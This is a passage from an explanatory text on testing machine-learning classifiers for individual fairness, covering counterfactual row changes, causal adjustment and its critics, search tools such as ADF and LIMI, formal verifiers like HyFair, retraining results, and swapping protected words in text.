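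The bank could answer a charge of discrimination by saying that a woman who earns 35,000 is less able to repay than a man who earns 50,796, whatever the reason for her salary. The researchers themselves say that causal adjustment compares women who don't qualify for a loan with men who do. Anyone who concludes from this comparison that the bank discriminates is therefore assuming that a lender should make up for unfairness that happened before the application.

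Kusner and colleagues let the tester adjust some columns and leave others alone. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. If applicants choose their departments freely, the tester should change the applicant's sex and leave the department as it is. If women avoid certain departments because of unfair pressure, the tester should change the department as well. The tester can compute either version, but can't determine from admissions data which one is fair.

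The equations are also hard to check. Suppose each value of U is as likely as its negative, so that 3 is as likely as −3. Consider a second model in which X = U outside the group and X = 2 − U inside it. This model gives the same distribution of redness in each group as the insurance model. But for the driver with a redness of 5, it gives U = −3 and a counterpart with a redness of −3 instead of 3. We can't tell the two models apart using data on race and redness, even from an experiment that assigned race at random.

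Kusner and colleagues accept that this problem is general, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and they advise treating whatever can't be tested as a provisional conjecture. A tester who uses causal adjustment should therefore publish the equations with the result, and should probably report the result of the plain flip too. In the insurance example, the two results together would show that the first insurer doesn't use race but does charge for something race influences.

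### Learning the adjustment from data

Few testers have a causal model. Dahal, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *TabChange*, propose learning the adjustment from the dataset instead. They first check how closely the protected attribute relates to every other column using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 for unrelated columns. For an attribute with two equally common values, it reaches about 0.69 if the other column fully determines the attribute. If no column scores above 0.1, TabChange flips the protected attribute and leaves the other columns unchanged.

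If some column depends on the protected one, TabChange trains three small networks. An encoder compresses each row into a short list of numbers, a discriminator predicts the protected attribute from that list, and a decoder reconstructs the row from the list and the attribute. Training adjusts the encoder to make the decoder more accurate and the discriminator less accurate. The list should then keep everything about the person except the attribute and whatever reveals it. To change a man's sex in the data, the tester encodes his row and decodes the result with "female". In the census data, sex has a mutual information of 0.27 with relationship, so the row for the man at the start of this section would go through the encoder.

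The procedure resembles Kusner and colleagues' three steps, with the list of numbers in place of the background variables. But it learns only which values tend to occur together, so reading the decoded row as what would have happened to this person requires causal assumptions. Kusner and colleagues had already argued, about an earlier encoder of this type, that making the hidden numbers independent of the attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

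Dahal and colleagues compared TabChange with two other generative methods. One was a conditional variational autoencoder, which also encodes and decodes rows but doesn't try to remove the old attribute value. The other was a diffusion model, which partly scrambles a row with noise and then restores it under the new value. A method succeeded on a row if it produced a natural counterpart and no other method produced a natural one closer to the original.

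| Data and attribute | How TabChange changed it | TabChange's success rate | Better of the two rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income, race | plain flip | 100% | 1.7% |
| COMPAS, race | plain flip | 100% | 12.2% |
| COMPAS, sex | plain flip | 99.4% | 12.2% |
| German Credit, age | plain flip | 43% | 32% |
| German Credit, sex | plain flip | 45% | 37.5% |
| Census income, sex | encoder | 63.9% | 32.8% |
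| NLSB (includes height and weight), sex | encoder | 69.5% | 28.6% |
| Synthetic data, sex | encoder | 44.1% | 32.2% |
| Synthetic data, race | encoder | 26.8% | 49.5% |
| Public health coverage, sex | encoder | 1.5% | 97.4% |
| Bank marketing, age | encoder | 3.8% | 85.3% |

TabChange won eight of the 11 comparisons, but five of those wins came from plain flips, which change only the protected attribute. The scoring favours these because no other counterpart can be closer to the original. When TabChange used its encoder, it won three comparisons and lost three, two of them by a wide margin. The encoder is also slow to train. With sex as the protected attribute in the census data, it took 46 minutes, compared with 18 for the autoencoder and less than one for the diffusion model.

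In this experiment, Dahal and colleagues call a changed row natural if it breaks none of the constraints that an algorithm extracted from combinations that occur often in each dataset. This rules out women listed as husbands if the algorithm finds the relevant constraint. It doesn't establish that the row describes a plausible person, much less the person a particular man would have been as a woman. Constraints drawn from past data may also reflect the patterns that worry the tester. If hardly any women in the data are engineers, a male engineer's counterpart may have to change jobs to count as natural. Dahal and colleagues also scored only the rows and never ran a classifier on the pairs, so their experiments don't show whether TabChange makes a fairness test more accurate.

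The results for German Credit suggest a problem with the 0.1 threshold. Neither sex nor age has a mutual information above 0.04 with any other column, so TabChange used plain flips, and more than half of the resulting rows broke the constraints. One likely reason is that TabChange applies the threshold to one column at a time, while many weak links can add up. COMPAS may have the same problem in a form the constraints don't detect. Race scores only 0.02 there, yet most of the 15.1% gap between races in the previous section must have come from other columns.

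Links between columns can also help with finding rows to test. CausalFT, the tool in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025), uses them to guide its search, and LIMI looks for realistic starting rows. But after finding a good row, a tester still has to decide how to change it.

### Whether sex or race is a separate switch

All of these methods assume that a tester can set the protected attribute separately from the rest of the person. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, criticized that idea in a 2019 article. As Álvarez and Ruggieri summarize the argument, comparing similar people who differ only in skin colour fails to capture how race affects every other part of their lives. This objection applies to the plain flip, and causal adjustment might seem to address it.

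Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal adjustment makes a deeper version of the same mistake. They criticize the assumption of modularity, which holds that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that one could change without disturbing the others. A graph of the Berkeley case has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. If the arrows are modular, one could remove the first, so that men and women chose departments alike, without changing what sex is or its effect on admission.

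Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Going to Mass on Sundays and believing in the resurrection of Christ are part of what Catholicism is, rather than causes or effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics started going to temple on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer refer to the same religion, so that scenario wouldn't isolate the effect of being Catholic as it is now. They think sex works the same way, in that part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a society is that people associate men with mathematics and steer women elsewhere.

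They also argue that discrimination by sex would make little sense if sex were only a bodily trait. Rejecting women would then be like an admissions officer rejecting people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it wouldn't be the distinctive wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning. On this view, the features that a causal graph lists as separate effects of sex are what make sex discrimination a special wrong. *Racial categories in machine learning (2018)* makes the related complaint that fairness research has paid little attention to how people come to have the race labels in a dataset.

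The objection is weaker against the plain flip when the flip is treated as an experiment on software. The sex column in a table is a number, and a tester can change it without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who never goes to Mass and observe the decision, but they dispute that the result shows the effect of being Catholic. If changing the sex code changes the census network's output, the network uses that code. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, since the network may still rely on proxies for sex.

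Consistency rules also hold up well against the objection. "Husband" means a married man, so replacing it with "wife" requires only a definition, not a causal theory. The objection applies most strongly to causal adjustment, which needs an equation for the effect of sex on salary or occupation and so treats sex as separate from them.

Kusner and colleagues defended such equations in 2017 by treating "race" and "sex" as shorthand for many more specific things, each of which someone might be able to change, even if nobody could change them all at once. For example, swapping the names on job applications changes the race that an employer perceives (and perhaps the social class). This argument seems a good defence of tests that change one such thing. It is less convincing for the imagined woman with a man's whole career, because the tester has to change everything at once and say what would follow.

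Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that critics overlook what a causal model can do. If its equations are right, changing the attribute also changes everything that depends on it, so the tester no longer compares people who are alike in all other respects. That answers the complaint about skin colour, but not the one about modularity, because the computation still starts from sex as a separate cause. Alvarez and Ruggieri also complain that Kohler-Hausmann's 2019 article offers no alternative. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do propose one, a diagram of the practices and beliefs that make up a social category, but they don't explain how to turn it into a test pair.

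*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) suggests a way to do without modularity. The usual computation overrides whatever determines the attribute and sets its value directly. A "backtracking" counterfactual instead keeps every equation and changes the background conditions so that they produce the new value. For a person's race, those conditions might include who their ancestors were and how their society classifies people. The method still requires a causal model, and the tester has to choose among the many backgrounds that could lead to the same change of race.

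## Searching for rows on which the decision changes

A tester also has to decide which rows to change. Next year's applicants will have combinations of values that are not in the dataset. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* lists how many different rows are possible in eight standard datasets, given the valid values of each column. The table shows four of these datasets, with the time a model would need to process every possible row at a million rows a second.

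| Dataset | Actual rows | Possible rows | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law school students | 20,708 | 9.2 million | 9 seconds |
| Census income | 45,222 | 4.8 billion | 80 minutes |
| Credit card customers | 30,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 23 days |
| KDD census | 284,556 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 131 years |

A tester can try every possible row on a small network trained on the law school data, and might even be able to do so with the census data. For the other two datasets, the tester has to choose which rows to try.

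The best place to search is near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to the other. In the toy lender from the first section, changing s from 0 to 1 raises the score by at most 1 and lowers it by at most 2. The decision for a row can therefore change only if its score at s = 0 is above −1 and no higher than 2. Outside that range, the protected attribute still moves the score but can't change the decision.

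Flips aren't always rare, though. Zhang and colleagues drew random rows for six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and the share that flipped ranged from 3.1% (sex in the census data) to 27.9% (age in German Credit). Even at 3.1%, a thousand random rows would contain about 31 flips, enough to show that the network uses sex. A search is more useful when flips are much rarer, or when the tester wants thousands of examples to retrain the network, as Zhang and colleagues did.

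### Aequitas and symbolic generation

Udeshi and colleagues' tool Aequitas (2018) introduced a two-phase search that most later tools kept. The global phase draws random rows from the whole valid range, as Themis does, and keeps the discriminatory instances. The local phase makes small changes to the unprotected features of each of these. Networks usually give similar rows similar scores, so the neighbours of a discriminatory instance are likely to be discriminatory too.

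The most effective version of Aequitas adjusts how likely it is to change each feature as it searches. If changing working hours leads to another instance, the program becomes more likely to change working hours again. But it uses the same probabilities for every row, even though different features matter for different people. In the toy lender, incomes up to 2 have no effect on the score, while incomes above 3 have a strong effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that Aequitas often generated rows it had already tried, so it produced new instances less often as the search went on.

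Agarwal and colleagues proposed symbolic generation in the same year. It fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs near one row. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income above 3 and at most 4 years in the job". The program reverses one condition and passes the new list to a constraint solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver returns a row from a different branch of the tree, which the program tests next.

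Symbolic generation covers the input space more systematically than random changes do, but the tree it uses only approximates the network, and solving takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it took 2,128 seconds to find 1,000 census rows on which changing the person's sex changed the decision. Aequitas took 158 seconds, and their own tool, ADF, took 79.

### ADF step by step

Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF) replaces random changes with changes based on the network's gradient, which measures how fast an output would change if each feature rose slightly. Attackers use gradients to find tiny changes that make a network misclassify an input, while ADF uses them to move a pair of rows until the decision boundary lies between them. ADF needs access to the network's internal parameters, which an outside auditor may not have.

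The global phase works as follows:

1. Take a real row x and try every other value of its protected attribute. If the label changes, x is a discriminatory instance and the search from this row ends.
2. Otherwise, choose the counterpart x′ whose score differs most from that of x.
3. For both rows, compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label.
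4. Compare the signs of the two gradients for each unprotected feature. If both are positive, the feature will go up by 1, and if both are negative, it will go down by 1. If the signs differ, the feature stays the same.
5. Apply the same changes to both rows, so that they still differ only in the protected attribute.
6. Replace any value outside the valid range with the nearest valid one. This is called clipping.
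7. Return to the first step with the new row, up to ten times.

If the network's current prediction is correct, raising the loss pushes both rows towards the boundary. Two rows with nearly equal scores would probably cross it together and still get the same label. ADF therefore picks the counterpart whose score differs most, which makes it more likely that one row crosses first.

The toy lender gives a one-step example. An applicant with 6 years in the job and an income of 2 has a score of 3 at s = 0 and 1 at s = 1. The lender approves any score above 0, so it approves both versions. A small change in income has no effect on either score, but an extra year in the job raises both. The search therefore takes one year away to move both versions towards a refusal. The scores fall to 2 and 0, so the lender now approves only the version with s = 0.

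Zhang and colleagues' example starts with the man from the census data whose row appeared earlier. The vectors below show his row, his female counterpart's row, the direction of movement, and the result before and after clipping. The value for sex is in bold.

- x = [4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 40, 100]
- x′ = [4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, **0**, 0, 0, 40, 100]
- direction = [0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, **0**, 0, 0, 1, −1]
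- x + direction = [4, 1, 6, 6, −1, 2, 1, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 41, 99]
- after clipping = [4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 41, 39]

(The published direction has a 1 in the sex column. This must be a misprint, since the algorithm never moves the protected attribute and the published result leaves it unchanged.)

The network gives the clipped row and its female version different labels, so the search has found a discriminatory instance after one move. But if the columns are in the usual census order, that move changed the man's type of employer, occupation, relationship status and country, and added one working hour to his week. His marital status would have changed too, but its code was already at the minimum.

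Most of these columns hold categories whose codes have no meaningful order, but the gradient treats the codes as quantities. Adding 1 to the occupation code replaces the man's job with the next one on the list. Clipping limits each column separately, so a row can end up with a relationship status that doesn't fit the marital status.

In the local phase, ADF tries to keep the two labels different while moving to nearby rows. It therefore prefers features with little influence on the output. If g and g′ are the gradients for the two rows, the weight of unprotected feature i is

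1 ÷ (|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|).

ADF divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get the probability of choosing that feature. The protected attribute gets a probability of 0. In the census example, working hours have the highest probability, 61%, followed by native country at 13%. No other column is above 8%, and marital status is among the lowest, at 0.2%. ADF picks a feature at random according to these probabilities and randomly moves it up or down by 1. In the example, hours fall from 41 back to 40, and the resulting row, [4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, **1**, 0, 0, 40, 39], is another discriminatory instance. ADF makes 1,000 such attempts for each instance from the global phase.

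### How much the gradient helps

Zhang and colleagues report that ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas on average. For sex in the census data, ADF found 47,644 and Aequitas found 2,930. Much of this difference comes from the global phase, where ADF found 334 instances from 1,000 starting rows and Aequitas found 37. Each method then made 1,000 local attempts from each of these instances. ADF ended with about 143 instances for each one it started from, and Aequitas with about 79.

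The comparison of global phases somewhat favors ADF because it can check up to ten versions of each starting row, while Aequitas, which searches randomly, checks one. If the decision changes on a random row with probability p, it changes on at least one of ten independent random rows with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The table uses this formula to estimate what random search would find with ten tries. Each test had 1,000 starts, or 600 for German Credit.

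| Data and attribute | Random search, one try | Random search, ten tries (estimate) | ADF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income, sex | 37 | 314 | 334 |
| Census income, race | 95 | 631 | 456 |
| Census income, age | 101 | 655 | 658 |
| Bank marketing, age | 43 | 356 | 872 |
| German Credit, sex | 47 | 335 | 451 |
| German Credit, age | 175 | 581 | 594 |

The gradient seems to have helped a lot on the bank data and somewhat for sex in German Credit. On the census data, ten random tries would have done about as well for sex and age, and better for race. ADF also starts from real rows and changes them in small steps, so the rows it finds may resemble real people more than random rows do.

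### EIDIG, NeuronFair and LIMI

Two later tools kept ADF's two phases and changed how it uses gradients. EIDIG (2021) follows the gradient of the network's output instead of its loss. It also adds momentum, so each move continues partly in the direction of earlier ones, and it recomputes the gradient less often in the local phase. NeuronFair (2022) looks for "biased neurons", whose outputs differ strongly between the two members of a pair. It then changes the rows to widen those differences.

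LIMI aims for realistic rows. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Latent Imitator* that earlier searches can produce impossible cases, such as a loan for a ten-year-old. They first train a generative adversarial network on the dataset. Its generator learns to turn a list of random numbers z into a row, while another part is trained to tell generated rows from real ones. LIMI then searches among these lists instead of among the rows themselves.

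It generates a million rows, runs the model on them and keeps the ones with confident predictions. From these it fits a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, between lists that lead to one label and lists that lead to the other. It can then move any list to this boundary in a single step:

z₀ = z − ((w·z + b) ÷ |w|²) w.

For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and z = (3, 4), then w·z + b is 20 and |w|² is 25. The step subtracts 0.8 × (3, 4), which gives the boundary point z₀ = (0.6, 0.8). The model's real boundary is unlikely to be flat, so LIMI also tries one point on each side, at a distance of 0.3. It turns all three points into rows and changes the protected attribute in each until it finds a row on which the decision changes. LIMI needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose parameters are secret.

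Xiao and colleagues gave each method up to an hour on the same networks. The table shows two of their seven tasks.

| Method | What guides the search | Census income, sex | German Credit, age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aequitas | past successes | 3,484 | 1,645 |
| Symbolic generation | decision tree and solver | 1,806 | 12,854 |
| ADF | gradient of the loss | 11,540 | 6,090 |
| EIDIG | gradient of the output | 12,503 | 6,494 |
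| NeuronFair | biased neurons | 12,791 | 6,532 |
| LIMI | boundary among generated rows | 86,065 | 261,504 |

Over all seven tasks, EIDIG found 3% more instances than ADF on average, and NeuronFair found 4% more. LIMI found about 18 times as many as NeuronFair, but its generator took another 13 minutes on average to train.

Symbolic generation beat ADF on five of the seven tasks, although ADF had won on all six tasks in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison. Zhang and colleagues didn't have the original code for symbolic generation and rewrote it from the published description, which may explain part of the reversal. Rankings of these tools evidently depend on who runs the comparison, at least when the differences are smaller than LIMI's lead.

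LIMI's rows are also more realistic by Xiao and colleagues' measure, which compares the found rows with the original data on the distribution of each column and the relationship between each pair of columns. LIMI scored above 0.8 out of 1 on every task, and on average 20% higher than the other methods. But the measure scores a whole set of rows, so a set can score well and still contain some impossible people. LIMI also creates the second member of each pair by flipping only the protected feature, so a realistic married man can still become a female husband, which is the problem of dependent features from the previous section.

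### CausalFT

CausalFT (2025) is an add-on to existing search methods. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, the paper that presents it, reports that a protected attribute often affects a prediction in combination with one particular other feature. In the paper's census network, for example, age interacted strongly with marital status and hardly at all with education.

The tool builds a causal graph from the training data and picks the feature that the protected attribute directly affects most. It lets the two rows in a pair differ in both this feature and the protected attribute, which gives the search a wider variety of starting pairs. It then keeps both features fixed while the base method changes the others.

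Under this relaxed definition, a separated man and a married woman could count as a pair, even though marital status might explain a difference in their predictions. But CausalFT uses this definition only to guide the search. Before counting a pair, it looks in the test data for a row that differs from one member only in the protected attribute. In this example, it found a married man who matched the married woman in everything else, and the network gave the two different predictions, so they meet the strict definition. On one census network with sex as the protected attribute, the search produced 4,314 pairs on average. Of these, 649 failed the strict definition, and the tool repaired 476 of those.

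CausalFT's counts still measure something different from ADF's. CausalFT accepts a pair only if at least one row comes from the test data and so describes a real person, whereas ADF accepts any counterpart with valid values.

The paper reports an improvement in 1,209 of 1,296 cases, or 93%. These cases come from 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, six search methods, four models and three measures. Only one measure, the share of generated rows that are discriminatory instances, concerns how well the tool finds such instances, and it accounts for 432 cases. Even if all 87 cases without an improvement were among these, the share would still have risen in 345, or 80%. The other two measures are gaps between groups among the generated rows, and as the first section explained, rows from a search can't show how a group fares in a real population.

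The improvements are often small. On the same census network, CausalFT raised ADF's share from 27.2% to 28.4% but lowered EIDIG's from 30.8% to 30.1%. The paper highlights a larger improvement on Dutch census data, where NeuronFair's share rose from 30.2% to 34.4%, or 420 more instances among 10,000 rows.

It is also doubtful that CausalFT's causal graphs show real causes. In the graph for the census data, age affects marital status, which affects sex. Marital status can't affect a person's sex, so that arrow must reflect a correlation in the data. A wrong graph can still help the search if it identifies a useful feature. In tests by CausalFT's developers, choosing the feature by correlation instead gave worse results in 64% of cases and about the same results in 34%.

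### Proving that no row flips

A search that finds nothing may have stopped too early or got stuck. Gradient methods have particular trouble in flat regions. In the toy lender, the gradient at an income of 2 is 0 because the first hidden unit is off, although a large enough rise in income would switch it on.

A proof of fairness has to cover all possible rows. The usual approach connects two copies of the network to the same unprotected inputs but gives each copy its own protected input. A solver then looks for values that make the copies disagree. If it finds such values, they form a test pair. If it establishes that none exist, the network is fair on every valid input.

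The solver needs the network written as equations and inequalities. The weighted sums are already linear, but the max function isn't. HyFair, a tool from Akash and colleagues' 2025 paper, handles this by writing each weighted sum as h − n, where neither h nor n can be negative. A switch that can only be 0 or 1 forces one of them to be 0, so h always equals the unit's output. In the toy lender, the first unit's weighted sum for an income of 2 at s = 0 is −1, so h = 0 and n = 1. A problem with linear conditions and such switches is called a mixed-integer linear program.

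HyFair uses the solver to find the largest possible difference between the two copies' scores. For the toy lender, that difference would be 2. Akash and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.05, so the network fails if changing the protected attribute can move a predicted probability by more than five percentage points.

Every hidden unit needs a switch in each copy. The largest network in Akash and colleagues' experiments has 318 units, so its two copies need about 636 switches, with 2⁶³⁶ on-off patterns to check in the worst case. A solver can rule out most patterns without trying them, but the work still grows quickly with network size. Their 20 networks have 10 to 318 units, far fewer than a modern language model.

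Fairify, which Biswas and Rajan published in 2023, uses the same two-copy idea with a different type of solver, one that checks whether any values satisfy a logical formula. It splits the input space into smaller parts and simplifies the network within each part before calling the solver. PyFair, the tool in Huang and colleagues' paper on concolic testing, runs the two copies on an actual pair of rows, records which units switch on, and uses a solver to find a pair that would produce a different pattern. It then runs the new pair and repeats the process. If it works through all the patterns without finding a disagreement, it has proved that none exists, but this can take too long for larger networks.

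Akash and colleagues compared HyFair with Fairify on 12 networks trained on the census data and eight trained on the bank data. HyFair found more violations in 17 of the 20. On one census network, HyFair took half a second on average to find the first violation, while Fairify took 81 seconds.

Akash and colleagues also say that HyFair certified two of the bank networks as fair, but in the same comparison Fairify found violations in both, about eight per run in one of them. A network that is fair everywhere has no violations, so either the two tools checked slightly different conditions or at least one of the results is wrong. Akash and colleagues warn that the certification depends on a time limit and on the starting row, and that it may not guarantee fairness in general. It seems wise to run a second tool before relying on a certificate, and to rerun the network on any counterexample that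 either tool reports.

### How many different answers one row can get

A search can produce more violations than people have time to read. Akash and colleagues rank them by k, the number of distinct groups among a row's outputs (the count from the first section), and call this measure *k-discrimination*. With a tolerance of 0.05, probabilities from 0 to 1 fall into 20 bands, so k can be at most 20. k also can't exceed the number of versions of a row, which makes it hard to use k to compare datasets with different protected attributes.

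Proving an upper limit on k would take k + 1 copies of the network, which quickly becomes impractical. HyFair therefore uses the solver only to find a violation to start from, then switches to simulated annealing. This search proposes another row and moves to it if its k is at least as high as the current row's. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a row with a lower k, but less often when the drop is large. If the search stops improving, HyFair uses the solver again to find a new starting point.

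Four-hour searches found at least one row with k = 20 in six of the 12 census networks. In such a row, changing only the protected attributes could move the predicted probability of a high income from below 5% to above 95%. Violations made up 98% of the rows that the search tested in one network and 0.4% in another. The two networks had almost the same accuracy, 83.4% and 83.0%, so a network with few violations doesn't have to be much less accurate.

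Probabilities of 0.049 and 0.051 fall into different bands although they are almost equal, so k = 2 may reflect only a tiny difference in output. High values of k are more informative, because outputs in 19 or 20 bands must be spread over nearly the whole range.

To describe where the worst violations occur, HyFair also samples rows around them and fits a decision tree that separates rows with high k from the rest. For one census network, a branch of the tree describes people without a civilian spouse who work no more than 64 hours a week, have capital gains of at most $11,000, and have certain types of employer and countries of origin. A developer can investigate a rule like this more easily than 2,000 separate rows.

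### What a count of instances shows

Once a search has found one genuine flip, finding more adds less evidence of unfairness than it seems to, because the count depends heavily on the search. For age in the census data, ADF found 256,980 discriminatory instances in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 12,078 in Xiao and colleagues' one-hour test, but this does not mean that the second network was 21 times fairer.

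Many of the instances are also near-copies of each other. In the census example, 61% of the first local moves change only the man's working hours, by one hour. Versions of him who work 40 and 41 hours both add to the count, although they reveal the same problem. Papers also differ in how they count a pair. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* treats both members of a pair as discriminatory instances, while ADF adds only one to its results.

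For sex in the census data, 18% of the distinct rows that ADF generated were discriminatory instances, compared with 3.1% of random rows. The first figure is higher because ADF searches where flips are common. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of actual applicants the network treats differently.

Some of the rows may also not correspond to any real person. For each instance that looks important, the tester can check whether the dataset contains a similar person and whether the flip disappears after a small, realistic change to the row. HyFair applies a few consistency rules, but Akash and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic rows may remain.

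Counts are most useful for comparing two versions of the same network, both tested with the same search, time limit and starting rows. A developer can then tell whether a repair has made flips harder to find.

### Retraining on the found rows

The most common repair is to give both rows in each pair the same label, add them to the training data and retrain the network. Someone has to choose the label, since the test doesn't show which of the two decisions was wrong. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* copies the real row's label to the generated one. If that label is unfair, the network learns to make the same unfair decision for both rows.

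Zhang and colleagues added a random 5% of the instances they had found, then measured the number of new random rows on which the decision changed. This is a better check than repeating the search, because it doesn't depend on which rows ADF tends to find.

| Data and attribute | Rows that flip before retraining | After, with Aequitas's instances | After, with ADF's instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
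| Census income, sex | 3.14% | 2.33% | 1.65% |
| Census income, race | 9.75% | 7.05% | 6.15% |
| Census income, age | 10.88% | 4.03% | 2.26% |
| Bank marketing, age | 4.60% | 1.68% | 1.19% |
| German Credit, sex | 7.68% | 4.58% | 3.93% |
| German Credit, age | 27.93% | 13.91% | 12.05% |

On average, retraining with ADF's instances reduced the share of flips by 57%, compared with 45% for Aequitas. ADF had found 25 times as many instances, so most of the extra ones contributed little, as one would expect of near-copies. Every network still had some flips, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate the networks were after retraining.

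Xiao and colleagues found that retraining on LIMI's instances improved their measure of individual fairness by 46% on random rows but by only 33% on real rows from the original datasets. The 33% figure is closer to what a bank's customers would notice.

In other experiments, retraining with CausalFT's instances lowered the share of discriminatory instances in a new search by up to 29 percentage points, but neural networks lost up to 5.8 points of accuracy. The paper calls this loss relatively small. On the census data, the loss was about five points. A program that always predicted an income of at most $50,000 would be right for 76% of the training rows there, so a network with an accuracy of 83%, like some of those in HyFair's experiments, would lose most of its advantage over that program if its accuracy fell by five points.

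Akash and colleagues found that retraining reduced accuracy less but was less reliable at reducing violations. Across 18 networks, retraining changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.2 points. The share of violations among the rows tested fell in 12 of the networks, in one case from 90.5% to 0.2%. It rose in the other six, including from 57% to 81% in a census network. The highest k also rose in several networks, including some where violations had become less common. The researchers suspect that retraining creates new weaknesses while it removes old ones.

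They also tried leaving the network unchanged and blocking any query that matched HyFair's rules for high k. This worked better than retraining in many cases, and reduced violations in one census network from 88% to 38% of the rows tested. The reported accuracy stayed the same, but that figure can't account for the people whose queries the system refuses to answer. A lender would have to send those people's applications to a human, or to another model that needs the same test.

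## Replacing protected words in text

A table usually records a person's sex in one column. A paragraph may signal it a dozen times, through pronouns, titles, family words and a first name, and it may mention other people whose sex shouldn't change. The procedure for text therefore needs some extra steps:

1. Build a list of protected terms and the terms that can replace them.
2. Find the listed terms in the text and work out which person each one refers to.
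3. Replace the terms that refer to the person whose attribute is changing.
4. Repair the grammar and anything else that no longer fits.
5. Check that the new text makes sense and that nothing else has changed.
6. Run the model on both texts and compare the answers.

Lists of protected words differ in size and scope. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) used 50 identity terms, such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim". In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) started from 785 terms for sex, race and age, including first names, and used name-recognition software to find others. They deliberately left words like "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged. These words are stereotypically linked with one sex, but replacing "surgeon" would change the person's job.

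Many listed words have other meanings. "Black" can describe a person or a car, and "straight" can describe a road. Qian and colleagues note that some earlier tools left out "black" and "white" for this reason, so those tools couldn't test two of the most common words for race. A program will also make mistakes if it replaces strings of letters instead of whole words, such as turning "manager" into "womanager".

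### A sex swap in one paragraph

Suppose a model ranks requests for housing support by urgency, and a tester wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. One request reads:

> Mrs Anna Reid needs help with her rent. She lost her job as a waitress in May, and her sister Clara has been lending her money. Clara says she can't go on, because her husband is ill. Anna is a mother of two, and the council wrote to her last week.

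The simplest program swaps every listed word for its opposite and always turns "her" into "his". If its list lacks first names and the word "waitress", it produces this:

> Mr Anna Reid needs help with his rent. He lost his job as a waitress in May, and his brother Clara has been lending his money. Clara says he can't go on, because his wife is ill. Anna is a father of two, and the council wrote to his last week.

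If the model ranks this version lower, the tester can't tell whether it reacted to the tenant's sex or to the garbled text. A careful swap gives:

> Mr Adam Reid needs help with his rent. He lost his job as a waiter in May, and his sister Clara has been lending him money. Clara says she can't go on, because her husband is ill. Adam is a father of two, and the council wrote to him last week.

| Words in the original | Person they describe | Replacement |
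| --- | --- | --- |
| Mrs, Anna | Anna | Mr, Adam |
| "She" lost her job | Anna | he |
| "her" rent, job and sister | Anna | his |
| lending "her" money, wrote to "her" | Anna | him |
| waitress, mother | Anna | waiter, father |
| sister, Clara, "she" can't go on, "her" husband | Clara | no change |
| husband | Clara's husband | no change |

"Her" occurs six times and needs three different treatments. It can correspond to either "his" or "him", so the program has to work out its grammatical role. "His" is usually right when a noun comes straight after "her", but "lending her money" is an exception, because Clara is presumably lending money to Anna, not lending out Anna's money. Swapping a man for a woman is easier, because "him" always becomes "her", and "his" becomes "her" before a noun and "hers" elsewhere.

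The program also has to identify which words refer to Clara, including the "she" who can't go on. Grouping words that refer to the same person is called coreference resolution. The program must also work out whom each family word describes, so that it changes "mother", which describes Anna, but keeps "sister", which describes Clara.

If a tester changes Anna to Adam in a text that mentions her husband, the tester has to choose between "his husband", which puts Adam in a same-sex marriage, and "his wife", which changes the sex of a second person. Qian and colleagues' data include a passage that changes Queen Victoria to King Victor and describes Albert's future role "as his husband". If a model answers differently about Victor than about Victoria, the cause could be his sex or his marriage to a man.

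Even the correct version loses some information. "Mrs" indicates that Anna is or was married, while "Mr" says nothing about Adam's marital status. The tester could avoid this by using "Ms" in the original. Keeping the surname also helps, since a new one might suggest a different ethnic background. The new first name can introduce other differences, which the next section covers.

### Four ways to make the pairs

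Templates avoid most of the work of replacing words in existing text. The tester writes a sentence with a slot for the person and fills the slot with different words. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus this way in 2018. It contains 8,640 short sentences made from 11 templates, such as a person's name followed by "feels angry". CheckList, a 2020 toolkit for testing language software, also relies on templates that people write by hand. With templates, the tester controls every word and can check each template once instead of reading thousands of sentences. But few real documents resemble these short sentences, and a model that handles them well may still mishandle a two-page letter.

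A template also fails if the words don't fit the slot. In *GenFair*, Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) wrote 15 templates for testing chatbots, including a question about how "being" a member of some religion has influenced a person's worldview. Their list of religions has entries like "Islam" and "Judaism", so filling the slot literally gives "How has being Islam...". Even with better grammar, the question would be a poor test, because sensible answers about a Muslim's worldview and a Christian's should differ.

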